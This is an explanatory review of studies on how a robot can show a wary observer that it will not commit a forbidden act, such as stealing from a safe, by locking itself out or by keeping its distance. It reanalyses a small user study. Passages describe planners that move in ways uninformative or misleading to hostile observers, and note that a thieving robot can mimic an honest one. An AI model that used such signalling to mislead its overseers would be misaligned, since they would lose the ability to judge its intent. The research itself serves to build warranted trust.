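An observer who has inferred an agent's likely intention still has to decide whether to rely on it. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked whether people's estimates of what a robot can do and what it is trying to do each affect that decision. They had 400 people recruited online play a game with a simulated drone that searched for targets, made maps and fought fires. Half were told that a robot chose where the drone went and half that another player did, although software made the choices in both cases. The drone was either good or bad at its job, and either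 bold or cautious. In each round, participants either let the drone choose its own location or gave up points to take over, then rated its capability, its appetite for risk and their overall trust on scales from 0 to 100.

Among the 200 participants who believed they were dealing with a robot, trust was 0.42 points higher for each extra point of perceived capability and 0.18 points higher for each extra point of perceived boldness. Participants gave all three ratings together, so these results show only an association, and one rating may have influenced the others.

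Participants decided whether to hand over control based on whether the drone's attitude matched their own. Risk-seeking participants were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was bold, and cautious participants were less willing. The statistical model explained these decisions less well without perceived intention than without capability, and overall trust alone explained them much less well than the full model did.

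"Intention" in this experiment meant willingness to take risks. None of the drones had a harmful goal, so the 0.18 does not measure how much a suspicion of theft would matter. The finding about matching attitudes applies more readily to the caretaker. A successful counter-plan is evidence of ability, because the agent had to work out what to block and get there in time, but the guard and the rival in the table are equally able. If caretakers resemble Xie and colleagues' participants, their willingness to leave the robot alone with the safe should depend heavily on whether they think it is a guard or a rival.

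### Showing a goal and showing what one avoids

An agent that knows it has an observer can make its goal easier to infer by moving legibly. In 2013 Anca Dragan and colleagues separated legible motion from predictable motion, which is what an observer would expect who already knew the goal. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups moves predictably if it goes straight there, and legibly if it swings out to the left early on. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give the usual score:

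Legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to time t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

T is the length of the motion and G is the true goal. The score is the average probability the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments. For example, a motion might have four steps, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the observer gives the true goal probabilities of 50%, 50%, 80% and 100% along the direct path, that path scores 0.61. A path that bends away from the wrong goal and gives 60%, 80%, 90% and 100% scores 0.76.

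Early studies with people supported the idea but found limits to it. When the robot moved legibly, more of the participants in Dragan and colleagues' study guessed its goal correctly, and they did so sooner. In further work that year, Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa found that exaggerating the motion past a certain point made observers less confident. In *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork*, Lo, Short and Thomaz (2020) had people walk with a robot to a destination that only the robot knew. One version of the robot moved legibly throughout, and another revealed its direction only when its partner needed to know. The second version scored as well as or better than the first on all 18 questionnaire items.

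More recent planners take account of who can see the agent. In one of Yammanuru and colleagues' simulations, the path that would have been most legible to an all-seeing observer never entered the only observer's field of view, so it gave that observer no information. Their planner's path stayed in view and revealed the goal 65% of the way along, compared with 75% for the straight path. The planner can also handle a mix of friendly and hostile observers. It gives each one a score from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly) and looks for a path that is clear to the friendly ones and uninformative or misleading to the hostile ones. The observers were all formulas, so nobody knows how people would respond. If a caretaker knew that a robot planned this way, a clear signal would be reassuring only if the robot counted the caretaker as friendly.

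All of this work concerns an agent with a destination to reveal. The caretaker wants to know whether the robot will stay away from the safe, and the robot can't show that by arriving somewhere. Moving away from the safe only temporarily lowers the probability that the safe is its goal. The cost formula uses the robot's starting point and current position, so the probability rises again if the robot turns round and comes back. A patient thief can also mop floors all morning exactly as an honest cleaner would. Making the robot's true goal legible helps only if that goal is somewhere other than the safe, and a robot whose job is to clean every room has no single destination to reveal.

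If the door locks permanently, the cost of reaching the valuables becomes infinite. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the formula rules out theft as a goal, even if the robot had wanted to steal, because it treats a goal the agent can't reach as one the agent doesn't have. People discount impossible goals much less. Before seeing any moves, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred the goal the player could reach over an impossible one only 61% of the time, and once they had seen some moves, it hardly mattered which goals were possible. But the impossible goal in those puzzles had been impossible from the start, and the player might not have noticed. A robot that locks itself out in front of the caretaker has visibly chosen to make the goal impossible, which may affect people's judgments more.

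## How can an agent plan against its own possible misconduct?

To lock itself out of a room on purpose, a robot must know which acts the caretaker fears and recognise when it can no longer commit them. Rani and colleagues therefore add to an ordinary planning problem a list of forbidden acts and an imaginary agent that earns reward only by committing them. From this they derive two strategies: preemptive commitment, in which the robot gives up its ability to misbehave, and legible avoidance, in which it keeps that ability but moves in the way a wrongdoer would be least likely to move.

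### The task and the contracts

The robot's own job is a Markov decision process with a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that.

The value of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it follows the policy from there on. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total the agent can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

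Rani and colleagues represent a normative contract as a pair, C = (s, a), where a is an action the robot must not take in state s. This very simple form can't express a rule such as "ask before you go in" unless the state records whether the robot has asked.

The robot's planner also needs the list. If the caretaker is worried about a painting in the corridor and no contract mentions it, neither strategy will protect it or reassure anyone about it. The guard at the bridge had the same problem when his list of escape routes didn't include the boat.

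### Trust as a probability

Rani and colleagues adapted their trust formula from one in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023), by Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues. The original formula averages over the models that a robot might be following. Each model describes the robot's abilities, starting situation and goal.

Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the person's probability equals the true probability that the robot will satisfy the contract. Whether the person should let the robot carry on is a further question, because it depends on what is at stake. To answer it, they compare two expected values:

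Value of accepting = T · U₊ + (1 − T) · U₋

Value of refusing = −K

T is the probability that the robot satisfies the contract, U₊ is what the person gains if it does, U₋ is the negative result if it doesn't, and K is what the person loses by turning the robot down. Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 to the caretaker, losing the valuables is worth −1,000, and stopping the robot loses 5. If trust (T) is 0.75, letting the robot continue is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −242.5. That is worse than losing 5, so the caretaker should stop it. The caretaker should leave it running only if trust is above about 0.985.

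To test the theory, the researchers told 123 people recruited online about a robot, measured their trust in it with a 15-item questionnaire, showed them a video of the robot at work and measured their trust again. In the version of the study about the robot's purpose, two players competed to stack blocks. One was the participant's friend, and the robot might or might not be on the friend's side. Participants who saw it help the friend trusted it more than before, and clearly more than those who saw it help the rival. But among the 18 people who saw it help the rival, the fall in trust was not statistically significant. This is rather weak support for the part of the theory that matters most to the caretaker, whose doubts are all about purpose.

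Another version of the experiment suggests that a robot may be able to go out of its way without losing people's trust. Participants were told that the robot should do its job in the easiest way, and some of them then watched it dig out a buried purple block when another lay within easy reach. Their trust still rose, apparently because the robot finished the job. But nobody had given them a reason to suspect it, and a caretaker who already fears theft may be less accepting of a detour.

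Besides replacing models with policies, Rani and colleagues narrow the contract from a standard of performance to a single forbidden act. They also assume, for simplicity, that the observer considers every policy equally likely. This is hard to take literally, because a robot with four possible moves in each cell of a 5-by-5 room has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, nearly all of them aimless. The assumption matters less than one might expect, because trust is used only in the proofs. Neither planning method calculates it, and both rely on the imaginary agent instead.

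A person who doesn't trust a robot could also watch it. In her doctoral thesis, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, Zahedi (2023) looks for ways to do this without watching all the time. In one of her delivery tasks, the robot could take a safe route of 29 steps or a probably risky one of 22, and a supervisor who checks often enough removes the robot's incentive to take the shortcut. This approach relies on the human to prevent misconduct, whereas Rani and colleagues give that job to the robot.

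### An imaginary thief

The imaginary agent has its own Markov decision process, which Rani and colleagues call the norm violating MDP. It differs from the robot's only in the reward:

R_v(s, a) = R₊ if (s, a) is in the set of contracts, and 0 otherwise

R₊ can be any positive number. An agent that plans well for this reward breaks as many contracts as it can, as soon as it can. In the caretaker's case, it uses the robot's body to steal.

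Let Q_v(s, a) be the thief's Q-value for an action when it plans perfectly. If there is one contract, the thief can break it only once, and every action works as expected, then

Q_v(s, a) = R₊ · γᵏ

where k is the number of steps between this action and the earliest possible theft. The forbidden act itself has k = 0 and scores the full R₊. Actions that leave the thief further from the safe score less, and an action after which theft is impossible scores exactly 0. Q_v therefore measures how close each action brings the robot to a violation, whatever the robot is really trying to do. The robot can calculate it in advance for every state, and both strategies are built on it.

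### Giving up the ability

Preemptive commitment changes the robot's reward so that its own job pays nothing until it can no longer break a contract:

R_c(s, a) = R(s, a) if Q_v(s, a) = 0, and R₋ otherwise

The robot receives a penalty, R₋, at every step while the thief could still succeed. Once theft is impossible, it earns its normal rewards again. Given this reward, an ordinary planner will have the robot go promptly to the door, close it and then clean, since every step of delay adds another penalty and postpones the reward for cleaning.

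The method depends on Q_v staying at zero once it reaches zero. The thief's rewards are never negative, so Q_v, its expected total, can be zero only if no possible future after the action, however unlikely, contains a violation. Every later action therefore also has a value of zero, and the robot never returns to the penalised part of the world.

The penalty has to be large enough, but the published definition seems to allow one that is too small. It requires R₋ to be less than ε(1 − γ)R_min, where R_min is the worst reward in the robot's own task and ε allows for actions with uncertain results (it equals 1 when there are none). Suppose each step of the job has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. R₋ then has to be below −0.1, so −0.2 is allowed. A robot that left the door open forever would get a total of −0.2 ÷ 0.1 = −2, while one that closed it and worked indefinitely would get −1 ÷ 0.1 = −10.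 With no reward for finishing, or one too small or too distant, the robot would do better to leave the door open. The paper's proof relies on a heavier penalty than the definition requires. Setting R₋ below R_min solves the problem, because being uncommitted is then worse than anything in the task itself.

In some worlds, no penalty will help. Rani and colleagues point out that if every state can be reached from every other, the robot can always get back to where the forbidden act is possible, so Q_v never falls to zero. This is true of an open floor with no doors, or a building where the robot can reopen whatever it closes. Every action then incurs the same penalty, so the planner has no basis for choosing one policy over another. An engineer can detect this failure by checking whether the best achievable value is no higher than R₋ ÷ (1 − γ), the value of receiving the penalty at every step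 forever.

The test also allows no chance of failure. If a lock might fail once in a million attempts, Q_v stays slightly above zero, and using that lock does not count as commitment. Rani and colleagues suggest a looser version in which the robot counts as committed once Q_v is below some limit, but leave it for future work because the right limit depends on how much risk the observer will accept. A limit could also count a robot as committed when it is only far from the safe, because Q_v falls with distance as well as with real obstacles. With R₊ = 10 and γ = 0.9, a robot 29 steps from an unlocked safe has a value of about 0.47, so a limit of 0.5 would treat it as committed even though it could turn round at any moment.

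### The landmark behind the door

Preemptive commitment can be read as removing a landmark of the harmful goal. Pozanco and colleagues note that removing a landmark is the only sure way to make a goal unreachable in classical planning. Rani and colleagues don't describe preemptive commitment this way. Their test is based on the thief's value and doesn't identify which landmark the robot has removed.

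A standard test for landmarks shows how close the two ideas are. The test in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) deletes every action that would make a fact true, then checks whether any plan can still reach the goal in a simplified world where actions never undo anything. If no plan can, the fact is a landmark. For example, "the robot is in the room with the valuables" is a landmark for stealing them from the safe, because no plan for the theft is left without the actions that bring the robot into the room. A robot that permanently shuts the door from the outside removes those same actions from the real world.

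The preventing agent in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* may lose the race to a landmark. The robot's position is easier because it shares one body with the thief, so the thief can't move while the robot is on its way to the door. The robot can also know beforehand that its counter-plan is valid, because Q_v covers everything the thief could do. Pozanco and colleagues have to assume that a landmark stays removed, but here the condition Q_v = 0 checks this, since the penalty would continue if the robot could reopen the door.

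Having several contracts makes the task harder because the robot must make all of them unbreakable. It needs either one door that blocks access to everything or a separate way to give up each act that would break a contract. If it can shut off its access to the safe but not to the medicine cabinet, Q_v stays positive and the robot gets no credit for shutting off the safe.

### Keeping away

Legible avoidance doesn't need a door. In each state, the robot takes the action with the lowest violation value:

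π(s) = argminₐ Q_v(s, a)

Suppose an observer expects a thief to prefer actions with high Q_v but to choose imperfectly, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_v). This is a noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model. A thief is then least likely to take the action with the lowest Q_v, so seeing the robot take that action should count as evidence against its being a thief.

Legible avoidance is not a counter-plan in the strict sense, since the safe stays within the robot's reach. It also differs from ordinary legibility. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, look for the plan that makes an observer as certain as possible of the robot's true goal. They assume that the observer has a set of candidate goals that includes the true one. Legible avoidance doesn't need this assumption, which is an advantage when a caretaker has no idea what the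 robot is for.

The tradeoff for this advantage is that legible avoidance picks actions a thief would be unlikely to take, without considering whether an honest robot would take them. By Bayes' rule, an action is reassuring if an honest robot would be much more likely to take it than a thief would. Few thieves would back into a far corner, but few cleaners would either, so this action may not be reassuring.

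A robot that strictly followed the rule might end up in the corner and never clean anything. Rani and colleagues therefore require the policy to achieve a value of at least ℓ on the robot's own task. In ordinary legible planning, the robot has a fixed goal and chooses a clear way to reach it. Here its aim is avoidance, and it only has to do its job well enough to meet the minimum ℓ, which the designer sets. A higher ℓ leaves less room for detours. The paper proves that legible avoidance lowers mistrust for at least one value of ℓ, but the proof uses ℓ = 0, where the robot doesn't have to do its job at all. For a robot that also has to clean, the evidence comes from the experiment.

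Definition 4 in the paper by Rani and colleagues scores each action at −Q_v, adds up the scores over all states, and selects the policy that minimises the sum. Minimising these negative scores would favour the actions with the highest violation values and send the robot towards the safe. The surrounding text and the program both maximise, so "min" must be a slip. The paper's page describes it as a pre-proceedings version that may still see minor changes.

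To find the policy, a solver has to judge it by two standards at once. For the job, it follows the robot from its real starting point and discounts later rewards. For avoidance, it weights every state equally and considers only the action taken there, not what follows. The program therefore uses two sets of occupancy frequencies, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Without a further constraint, the solver could choose one set for a robot that cleans and another for a robot that hides. To make both sets describe the same robot, the program has an on-off switch for every pair of state and action. Exactly one switch is on in each state, and both sets can record an action only where its switch is on.

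The switches make this a mixed-integer linear program, in which some quantities must be whole numbers and the solver may have to search through many combinations. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, had already used integer programming to find a single deterministic policy under several discount factors. In Rani and colleagues' version, the account for the job counts only the reward for finishing, not penalties along the way, so a route through every puddle can meet the minimum as well as a dry route of the same length.

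### The choice at the door

Suppose the robot is at the switch that permanently closes the door, with R₊ = 10 and γ = 0.9. If it goes in, a thief could take the valuables three steps after this one, so the action scores 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. If it moves away down the corridor, a thief would need five steps, so that action scores 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, while closing the door scores 0.

We can work out what the caretaker might conclude by starting again from a 25% suspicion that the robot is a thief who will certainly steal if it can. We also assume that an honest cleaner would take each of the three actions equally often.

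| Robot's action | Violation value | Chance that a thief does this | Trust in the contract afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in | 7.29 | 80% | 56% |
| Move away | 5.90 | 20% | 83% |
| Close the door | 0 | 0.05% | 100% |

At the switch, both strategies lead the robot to close the door. Closing it has the lowest possible violation value, so a robot using legible avoidance does this, provided it can still do its job afterwards. Closing the door is also the action that ends the penalty, so a robot using preemptive commitment does the same.

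Commitment and avoidance lead to different behaviour when, for example, the switch is two steps closer to the safe than the robot is. A committing robot approaches the safe to reach the switch. An avoiding robot compares the values of its present actions, finds that moving away scores lower, and leaves. It reaches the switch only if its job takes it there. Approaching the safe may look bad to someone watching, and Rani and colleagues suspect that this is why participants in their experiment stopped the committing robot more often.

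The strategies also raise trust in different ways, which the last column of the table doesn't show. Trust is the sum over policies of P(C | π) · P_H(π), the chance that a policy keeps the contract times the chance that the robot is following it. Moving away affects only the second factor, by making the thieving policy less believable. Closing the door affects the first as well. Once the door is permanently shut, even a thief has to keep the contract, so a caretaker who still believes the robot is a thief should trust it 100%. This holds only if the caretaker knows that the door can't be reopened. Otherwise, the caretaker can only infer the robot's policy from its behaviour.

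That inference depends heavily on R₊, an arbitrary number. When the door closes, trust would rise from 75% to 99.95% with R₊ = 10, but only to about 83% with R₊ = 1, because the lower value makes the thief's preferences much weaker. The three actions rank in the same order either way, so the robot would make the same choice.

Avoidance can also build trust over time. In a long corridor where an honest robot would go either way equally often, five consecutive steps away from the safe would raise trust from 75% to 98.7%, just enough for the caretaker with the 98.5% threshold to leave the robot running. Each further step adds less trust because the difference in value between approaching and retreating shrinks with distance from the safe. The robot loses this trust once it turns back toward the safe.

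*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage gained through AI to trample them. It makes a similar distinction between costly signals, which convey information or change incentives, and foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act difficult or impossible. A closed door is a foreclosure guarantee, whereas keeping one's distance from the safe conveys information without making the act any harder.

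### What the planning costs

Rani and colleagues timed both methods in four simulated worlds, each in a small and a large version. In Safe Room the robot fetched a package and had to stay away from a wire, and in Corridor it went to a cleaning station and had to avoid spilling a chemical. Both worlds had a door that the robot could close but not reopen. Simple Grid had a trap and Puddle Grid a pit, with no door in either. The researchers ran avoidance with ℓ set to 0, 4 and 8, repeating every setting three times on a machine with an Apple M3 processor. These are the average times in seconds:

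| World | Size | Door | Commitment | Avoidance, quickest to slowest ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Room | 7 × 5 | Yes | 0.007 | 0.86 to 2.19 |
| Safe Room | 12 × 8 | Yes | 0.032 | 0.73 to 2.08 |
| Corridor | 8 × 5 | Yes | 0.008 | 2.30 to 6.78 |
| Corridor | 14 × 8 | Yes | 0.042 | 0.63 to 3.06 |
| Simple Grid | 5 × 5 | No | 0.002 | 2.28 to 16.77 |
| Simple Grid | 9 × 9 | No | 0.010 | 0.40 to 0.61 |
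| Puddle Grid | 6 × 6 | No | 0.003 | 0.14 to 24.43 |
| Puddle Grid | 10 × 10 | No | 0.012 | 0.15 to 0.24 |

Planning a commitment took less than 50 milliseconds in every grid, about as long as planning the job without considering the observer. But in the two grids without a door, commitment had no useful solution, because the robot could never make the violation impossible. Avoidance worked in all eight grids but took between 0.14 and 24.4 seconds to plan.

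The slowest avoidance run in each world was on the smaller grid. Rani and colleagues suggest that this is because choices in different states constrain each other more tightly there. A building's size would therefore be a poor guide to how long its robot needs to plan. The largest grid had only 112 cells, and every move in these tests worked as intended, so the planning times are weak evidence about a real building. They also exclude the one-time calculation of Q_v, which both methods need. The researchers did not report how far out of its way each strategy took the robot, which might matter more to an owner than a few seconds of computing.

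### Whose picture of the robot

Both strategies calculate the thief's options from the robot's model of the world, but the caretaker has a different model and judges the robot by that. Persiani and Hellström argue that a planner should work out how clear its behaviour is in the observer's model, which means reasoning about what the observer believes about the robot. They call this a second-order theory of mind.

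The difference between the robot's model and the caretaker's could undo a commitment. Suppose the robot has no arm and can't open doors, but the caretaker assumes that it can. The robot calculates that closing the door brings the violation value to zero, so it collects its normal rewards and goes off to clean. In the caretaker's model the value is still positive, because a thieving robot could come back later and open the door. The robot has made itself harmless without giving the caretaker any reason to think so. It could try to correct this by explaining that the door is now locked for good, but the caretaker would have to decide whether to believe it.

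## Do people trust an agent more when it signals that it will do no harm?

The most direct evidence comes from Rani and colleagues' user study of their two strategies, avoidance and preemptive commitment. Neither significantly raised people's overall trust, but participants thought an avoiding robot was less likely to mean harm or to be hiding something. Preemptive commitment improved none of the ten ratings, and participants stopped the committing robot more often than the others.

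### Thirty caretakers

The researchers recruited 30 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each $6 for about 20 minutes. Of the 30, 23 had never taken a computer science course and 27 had never taken one on AI. Each participant played the caretaker of some workspaces with a valuable item in them, and was told that an unknown person with unknown intent had deployed a robot there.

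Every participant watched three simulated robots on grid maps: a cleaner, a delivery robot and a collector. One took the best route for its job and ignored the observer, which the paper calls optimal behaviour. The second used legible avoidance, and the third used preemptive commitment. The researchers used all six ways of matching robots to behaviours and randomised the order of the films, so that a preference for the cleaner, for example, would not favour one strategy. None of the robots was meant to touch the valuable item.

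Each participant judged all three behaviours, so the researchers could compare how the same person rated each one. Differences between generous and harsh raters therefore don't affect the comparison, which helps a lot in a small study.

Rani and colleagues expected both strategies to earn more overall trust than optimal behaviour. They also expected avoidance to seem clearer, safer and more open about its intent than commitment. Finally, they predicted that people would be unlikely to stop a robot until it began doing damage.

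### What changed and what didn't

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher ratings are better, except for damage and hidden intentions. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the robot's behaviour had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. Where ratings differed significantly across the three behaviours, the researchers compared the behaviours in pairs. They adjusted the p-values for these comparisons upwards because three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a significant result by chance.

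| Rating | Optimal | Commitment | Avoidance | p, all three | p, avoidance and optimal | p, avoidance and commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 | .127 | – | – |
| Predictability | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 | .025 | .047 | .038 |
| Reliability | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 | .010 | .330 | .028 |
| Faith in future performance | 5.20 | 4.93 | 5.43 | .107 | – | – |
| Trying to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 | .004 | .011 | .011 |
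| Hiding its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 | .011 | .040 | .046 |
| Made its goal clear | 5.20 | 5.03 | 5.67 | .049 | .239 | .118 |
| Could predict its next action | 5.07 | 4.80 | 5.70 | .002 | 1.000 | .002 |
| Followed the rules | 5.67 | 5.20 | 5.90 | .048 | .495 | .114 |
| Safe to let it act alone | 4.50 | 4.30 | 4.83 | .097 | – | – |
| Participants who stopped it | 13.3% | 26.7% | 6.7% | – | – | – |

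Participants rated the avoiding robot as more predictable, less intent on damage and less secretive than the ordinary robot. They also rated it as more reliable, but this difference was significant only against the committing robot. For clarity and rule-following, the three-way tests gave p-values just under .05, but no two behaviours differed significantly. These tests don't fully support the paper's conclusion that participants consistently rated avoidance as more reliable and rule-compliant.

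Commitment had a worse average than optimal behaviour on all ten ratings, but none of the differences was significant. These results don't show that commitment damages trust, but there is no sign of the benefit that Rani and colleagues predicted. The results supported only one of their predictions about ratings, that people would think the avoiding robot was hiding less than the committing one.

The participants seem to have been less suspicious of the ordinary robot than they had reason to be from the story. They rated it 4.70 for trust, above the middle of the scale, and only 2.40 for trying to cause harm. Those harm ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.96, so at least one person must have given it a 6 or a 7. The avoiding robot's harm ratings averaged 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.72, so nobody can have given it more than a 4. Avoidance apparently reassured the few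 people who were worried, but it could do little for the rest. It might do more for people who start out with serious doubts, who are the people Rani and colleagues designed it for.

The questionnaire may also not have measured the benefit of commitment. Closing the door guarantees only one contract, but participants rated their overall trust in the robot. A caretaker could be certain that the valuables were safe and still think poorly of the robot. None of the ten questions asked how likely the robot was to harm the item once the door was closed, or whether the participant realised that it no longer could. The harm question asked whether the robot had been trying to harm the item, which invites people to judge its behaviour throughout the film.

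### Approaching the valuables

Rani and colleagues suspect that people stopped the committing robot because it approached the valuable item. They compare it to someone who looks like a threat while trying to dispose of a dangerous object. Their explanation is plausible, especially since Masters and colleagues found that people stayed suspicious longest of an agent loitering near a risky goal. But the committing robot both gave up an ability and went nearer to the item than the ordinary one did, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences people reacted to.

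Distance could also explain the good results for avoidance. On all ten ratings and in the number of stops, the avoiding robot did best, the ordinary one came second and the committing one came last. This order is suggestive, although the eleven results aren't independent because the same people gave all the answers. The paper doesn't report how far each route was from the item. If the ordinary robot's route lay between the other two, people who simply disliked robots near valuables would produce this order even if nobody read the robot's movements as a signal.

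Another difficulty with commitment is that the robot makes a bad impression before it commits. Suppose the caretaker starts with a 25% suspicion of theft, and an honest robot would go either way along the corridor equally often. If the robot takes two steps towards the safe, and the second leaves it two steps from a possible theft, the caretaker's trust falls from 75% to 65% and then to 53%. Trust would recover completely when the door closed, but a caretaker who stops the robot before then never sees it give up the chance to steal. The paper reports how many people stopped the committing robot but not when. If most of them did so during the approach, their ratings are weak evidence of how people react to a commitment they have seen.

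A rival explanation does not involve distance. *Going beyond the "self" in self-control* (Kristal and Zlatev, 2024) studied how people judge someone who handles temptation with a commitment strategy, an outside aid to self-control, instead of willpower. In a trust game played for real rewards, participants trusted people who chose a commitment strategy less than people who chose willpower. Choosing the strategy, rather than using it, reduced trust, mainly by lowering perceived integrity. This was partly because observers took the choice as a sign of past failures.

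A caretaker might similarly reason that an honest robot has no need to lock itself out, so one that does must have a reason. It is unclear whether people extend this thinking to machines. Kristal and Zlatev studied how people judge other people who face temptations, and people don't expect a cleaning robot to show willpower. Still, the study's finding leads to a different prediction, that observers who distrust the decision to commit should distrust it even when the robot never goes near the valuables.

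### How much thirty people can show

The study found no significant effect on overall trust, but it may have been too small to detect one. The published figures imply that the change in a person's trust rating between films had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With that much variation, a study of 30 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points, but the difference between avoidance and optimal behaviour was only 0.23. About 250 people would be needed for the same chance of detecting a difference that small.

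By the same rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on overall trust runs from −0.3 to +0.7 points for avoidance and from −0.8 to +0.2 points for commitment. Rani and colleagues expect that larger samples or higher stakes might show more significant differences. That could well happen for avoidance, but a larger sample in this setting seems at least as likely to show that commitment lowers trust as that it raises trust.

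Small samples can also make effects look too big. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) explain in *Crisis Ahead?* that studies with little chance of detecting an effect tend to overestimate the effects they do detect, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance. The drop in perceived harm from 2.40 to 1.40 might therefore be smaller in a repeat of the study. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, mention a research team that repeated its own small human-robot study in three ways with adequate samples and never reproduced the original result. Thirty people is not unusually few for the field, though. An analysis cited by Lebrun and colleagues found that most samples in papers at human-robot interaction conferences had fewer than 20 people per condition.

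Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false positive. Leichtmann and colleagues point out that five independent tests at the .05 level have a 23% chance of producing at least one. For ten tests, the chance is 40%. Rani and colleagues corrected for the three comparisons within each rating but not for having ten ratings. Two of the three-way tests, on trying to harm the item and on predicting the robot's next action, still pass a stricter threshold of .005 (.05 divided by ten). Seven of the ten tests were under .05, when chance alone would produce an average of 0.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it could explain any one of the weaker results, such as the .047 for predictability.

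One number in the results must be wrong. According to the paper's text, participants were significantly better able to predict the avoiding robot's next action than that of either other robot. But the paper's table gives a p-value of 1.000 for the comparison with optimal behaviour, which would mean no evidence of a difference. The averages are 5.07 and 5.70, and with the published standard deviations, a gap of that size can't produce a corrected p-value above about .6. Recalculating from the other figures in the same row gives a p-value below .05, so the text is probably right and the 1.000 is a mistake.

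The evidence on stopping is weak because the percentages represent so few people. Four stopped the ordinary robot, eight the committing one and two the avoiding one. Rani and colleagues list their prediction about stopping as supported but report no statistical test of it. They interpret the low rates to mean that most people would not step in until a robot was doing damage. But all the robots were avoiding the valuable item, so the study could show that most people left a harmless robot alone, but not what they would have done once damage began.

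The totals allow a rough test, which compares two robots by counting only the participants who stopped one and not the other. If both people who stopped the avoiding robot also stopped the committing one, then six people stopped only the committing robot and nobody stopped only the avoiding one, which gives p = .03. If nobody stopped both, the split is eight to two and p = .11. Between commitment and optimal behaviour, p is between .13 and .39. None of these would be significant after a correction for three comparisons. The eight stops are a good reason to run a larger study, but they are weak evidence of a difference between the robots.

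It is also hard to tell why the 22 people let the committing robot carry on. Rani and colleagues suggest that they were willing to tolerate ambiguous or mildly concerning behaviour. Some may have understood that the robot had made itself harmless, and others may not have cared much, since participants were paid $6 for completing the study, not for keeping the item safe. The researchers warn that the stakes were low, and that people might be more cautious if a violation could be catastrophic.

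A signal can also change what people do without changing their ratings. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports two studies of people meeting a robot head-on in a hallway. In the first, coordination improved when the robot's motion showed which side it would pass on. In the second, where the pedestrians had a distracting task, signalling a side still improved the measure of coordination, but people's ratings of the robot's strategies no longer differed significantly. A robot that shows which side it will take is helping someone get past, which is much easier to communicate than the absence of a plan to steal.

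### Telling distance and commitment apart

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the study or a follow-up that separates the two causes. It would not be hard to design one. The robot's route and the door have to vary independently, which takes four films:

| | Robot closes the door for good | Robot leaves the door open |
|---|---|---|
| Route passes near the valuables | It drives up to the door, closes it and goes to clean | It drives just as close, then goes to clean |
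| Route stays far away | It closes the door from a switch at the far end of the corridor | It passes the same switch without using it |

In the two films where the robot goes near the door, it should have some cleaning to do there, so that the robot that leaves the door open does not seem to have come for no reason. The researchers could define "near" using the radius of maximum probability used by Masters and colleagues, which takes account of the robot's other possible goals.

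If only distance matters, people should trust the two far robots equally, and the two near ones less but also equally. If people react to the choice to commit as they did in Kristal and Zlatev's experiments, they should trust the robot less whenever it closes the door, even from the far end of the corridor. If commitment does reassure people but the robot's approach cancels the benefit, they should most trust the robot that uses the distant switch. In that case, a building's owner could solve the problem simply by putting the switch somewhere harmless.

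A fifth film could show a timer closing the door while the robot is busy elsewhere. The valuables would be just as safe as when the robot closes the door itself, but the robot would not have chosen to close it. Any difference in trust between the timer film and the distant-switch film would have to come from how people interpret the robot's choice, whether as considerate or as an admission.

The researchers would have to tell participants that the door can't be reopened and check that they understood. Otherwise, a poor result for commitment might only mean that participants missed this fact. The researchers should also record when each participant stops the robot, because someone who stops it on its way to the door is judging a robot that hasn't yet committed itself, unlike someone who stops it afterwards.

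It would help to ask directly for the probability that the robot will harm the item. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) partly does this with a questionnaire that attaches a percentage range to each answer. For instance, choosing "agree" for "the robot is reliable" means expecting it to be reliable 61–80% of the time. Unlike a rating of 4.93 out of 7, these answers can be used directly in the trust formula.

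The researchers could raise the stakes by paying a bonus that participants lose if the item is harmed, and taking away a smaller amount if they stop an honest robot. They would also need to include a few robots that steal, or participants would soon learn that they earn more by letting every robot carry on. About 60 people would be enough to detect a difference of half a point in overall trust between two films, if ratings vary as much as they did in the 2026 study.

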